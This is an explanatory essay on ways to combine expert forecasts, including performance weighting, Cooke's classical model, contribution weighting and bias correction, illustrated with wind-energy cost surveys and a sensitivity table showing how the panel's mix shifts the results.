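Asking experts for ranges can improve the best guess too. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a question that asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella. Their best guesses averaged 533, but the true number was 200. When the researchers averaged the experts' probabilities instead, the median of the combined forecast was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, the typical error from averaging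 best guesses was 1.46 times as large as the error from this method. The comparison does not include the median best guess, which the wind surveys used.

### A small group of good forecasters

Organisers can instead rank the respondents by expertise and average only the best few. Mannes and colleagues tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists, ranking people by their past accuracy. The average of the top three to six people consistently beat the best-ranked person and did at least as well as the average of the whole panel. The published version of the research, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), recommends averaging the top five.

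The average of five people's forecasts can be as accurate as the average of a hundred if the five are individually more accurate, because people tend to make the same errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, averaging five forecasts reduces the typical error to 66% of one person's, and averaging 100 reduces it to 55%. The five therefore need individual errors 16% smaller than those of the hundred to match them. If errors were independent, the five would need individual errors 78% smaller.

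The method depends on a reliable way to identify good forecasters. Mannes and colleagues had records of past accuracy, but organisers of long-range surveys usually have only reputation to go on, which predicts accuracy poorly. Mannes and colleagues acknowledge that people often mistake confidence or talkativeness for expertise, though groups seem able to identify their better members, but not necessarily the best one.

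A group selected for past accuracy can also be one-sided. If costs were falling when accuracy was measured, the top five will probably all be optimists. Organisers could keep the mixture that Tichy recommends by choosing the best one or two forecasters from each group. The forecasters would be somewhat less accurate individually, but their errors would be more independent.

### Weights from test questions

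The classical model, developed by Roger Cooke, replaces reputation with a test. Experts answer questions from their own field whose true answers they do not know but the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a best guess and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The organisers score the answers in two ways, and multiply the scores to get each expert's weight:

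- Statistical accuracy is the probability that a reliable forecaster would do as badly as this expert by chance.
- Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

Statistical accuracy affects an expert's score much more than narrow ranges do. In a simplified version of the score, suppose two experts each answer ten questions. A reliable expert would have at least two answers fall outside the ranges 26% of the time, and at least seven about once in 110,000 tries. An expert with two misses would therefore score about 29,000 times as high as one with seven. Narrower ranges can't make up for that difference, and the model usually gives no weight to experts below a chosen accuracy score.

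Some such test is needed because many experts are not statistically accurate. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were. To check whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. The differences were far larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones.

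Organisers seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about, so Colson and Cooke checked the weighting method on the test questions. They set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the combined forecast on the other 20%. The weighted forecast scored better than an equally weighted one in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted forecast scored better in 42.

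The weighted forecasts won because their ranges were narrower. They scored 0.43 for statistical accuracy, against 0.54 for the equally weighted forecasts, on a scale where a perfectly reliable forecaster averages 0.5. The overall score multiplies accuracy by informativeness, and the narrower ranges raised informativeness enough to outweigh the lower accuracy. Weighted forecasts may therefore be less suitable for a government worried about being surprised, as nearly everyone was by wind costs after 2015.

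Earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results. One found that the weighted forecast did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests were unfair because they removed one question at a time, reset the weights and scored the forecast on the missing question. For example, if one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, the two experts deserve equal weight. But if a tester removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance on the missing toss. The objection is sound, although Cooke has a stake in the method's success.

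When groups on a panel disagree, the greatest danger is that very few people receive most of the weight. In 12 of the 33 studies, the best weighted combination scored the same as the single best expert. A wind survey weighted this way could reflect only one developer's opinion, even if the organisers had carefully balanced the groups.

The test questions must also resemble the real one. An engineer who knows how many offshore turbines Europe installed last year may have no special insight into costs in 2050. Good questions also take work to prepare, and Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The median respondent already spent 49 minutes on the 2015 wind survey, and ten test questions would have required another 30 numbers from each person.

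### Weights from past contributions

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight forecasters by how much each one improves the group's forecast, since a forecaster who is right when everyone else is right adds little. For every past question a person answered, they score the group's average forecast with and without that person, then average the differences. They give no weight to people who made the group's forecasts worse and weight the others in proportion to their contribution.

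If an event happens, the group's score is 100 − 100 × (1 − p)², where p is the average probability the group gave it. Suppose three people say 30% and a fourth says 90%. The average is 45%, which scores about 70. Without the fourth person, the average would be 30% and the score would be 51, so that person's contribution is +19. Without one of the other three, the average would be 50% and the score would be 75, so each of them contributes −5.

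This method automatically reduces the credit for people who think alike. If a fifth person joins and also says 90%, the two people who said 90% each contribute only about +9. Seven colleagues who always agreed would similarly split the credit, whereas counting individuals would give each of them full credit.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 volunteers' forecasts of current events and on 13 years of economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. In the current-events study, the method beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. The results for the economic forecasts were similar.

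Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy requires a long record of settled questions from the same people. In the current-events study, only the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions received weights. The forecasters in the wind surveys have no such record for costs decades ahead. A short record could also reward a bias that happened to match the outcome, such as optimism about wind costs after 2015.

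### Correcting a group for its past errors

If a group has usually been too cautious, organisers could add its average past error to its next forecast. This is the only method here that could remove a bias the whole panel shares, because it compares forecasts with outcomes instead of with one another.

Correcting each group's forecast by its past error can go badly wrong, as the wind surveys show. In 2015, manufacturers expected offshore wind costs to fall 4% by 2020 and developers expected 11%, but by 2019 costs had fallen at least 28%. The manufacturers' forecast was at least 24 points too low and the developers' at least 17. Adding those errors to the forecasts they made in 2020 would raise the manufacturers' expected cost reduction by 2035 from 43% to 67%, and the developers' from 28% to 45%. The correction would widen the gap between the groups from 15 points to 22, based on only one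 period of falling costs.

Correcting a group's forecasts in full for its past bias is worthwhile only after many independent outcomes. Suppose a group is 5 points too cautious on average, and its errors typically vary by 15 points around that. After nine outcomes, the estimate of its bias is typically wrong by 5 points (15 ÷ √9), so a full correction replaces a 5-point bias with a 5-point random error. Applying half the correction halves the expected squared error from the bias and its estimate, compared with applying all of it or none.

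Few expert groups have nine independent outcomes on record. The currency forecasters do, but their record mostly covers one period in which the yen rose. A correction may also fail if respondents hear about it, because anyone trying to influence the result could exaggerate to offset it.

### Reporting the groups separately

Organisers can also report each group's forecast separately. If a report gives a 2030 offshore price of $154 according to manufacturers and $108 according to developers, the government with a $125 limit can see that its decision depends on which group it believes. A combined price of $120 or $131 hides this. If the limit were $170 or $90, both forecasts would fall on the same side of it, so the disagreement would not affect the decision.

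*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public separately, so readers can see where the groups agree and disagree.

One practical objection to reporting only separate group forecasts is that many users need one number for a budget or a computer model. If the organisers don't supply it, readers will make their own or pick the group they like. Separate figures can also look more reliable than they are. For floating wind, the 2015 report's medians for people who knew the Middle East and Africa are based on two people. Publishing a combined forecast beside the group results, with the number of people in each group, largely answers both objections.

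### Steps for organisers and readers

Organisers should decide which groups matter before they send invitations, and set a target number of replies for each. When errors within a group have a correlation of 0.3, ten people provide as much information as 2.7 independent forecasters, and twenty provide as much as 3.0. After about ten replies, it is therefore usually better to invite someone from another group. Comparing groups requires more people in each, because each group's own forecast must be precise.

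The survey should ask for each respondent's employer, and whether the employer or the respondent would gain from a high or low outcome. "Industry" is too broad a category because a turbine maker and a wind farm owner may want different prices. Organisers should also record when several respondents work for the same company or answered together. They should decide in advance how to combine the answers, so that nobody can choose a method for the result it gives.

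For each group, the published report should give the forecast and range, the number of people invited and the number who replied. If a group is so small that its figures would reveal an individual's answers, organisers can merge it with a similar group and say so.

Anyone with group results and sample sizes can then test how much the forecast depends on the mix of groups. The table shows this test for fixed-bottom offshore wind in the 2015 survey, again treating each group's median as its average.

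| Mix of respondents | Cost reduction by 2030 | Cost reduction by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mix | 27% | 41% |
| Five groups with equal weight | 26% | 41% |
| No manufacturers | 29% | 41% |
| Half manufacturers | 19% | 41% |
| Half developers and owners | 31% | 42% |

The 2030 forecast ranges from 19% to 31%, while the 2050 forecast hardly changes. A reader could reasonably treat the 2030 figure as a result of who was asked and the 2050 figure as the groups' shared view, which could still be wrong.

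The same test helps when a survey is repeated. Between 2015 and 2020, leading experts grew from 13% to 33% of the respondents on onshore wind. Their forecast for 16 years ahead rose from 27% to 29%, while everyone else's stayed at 24%. When each group is weighted by its size, the combined forecast rises from 24.4% to 25.6%. With the 2015 mix of respondents, it would have risen only to 24.6%, so most of the apparent increase in optimism comes from a change in who answered.
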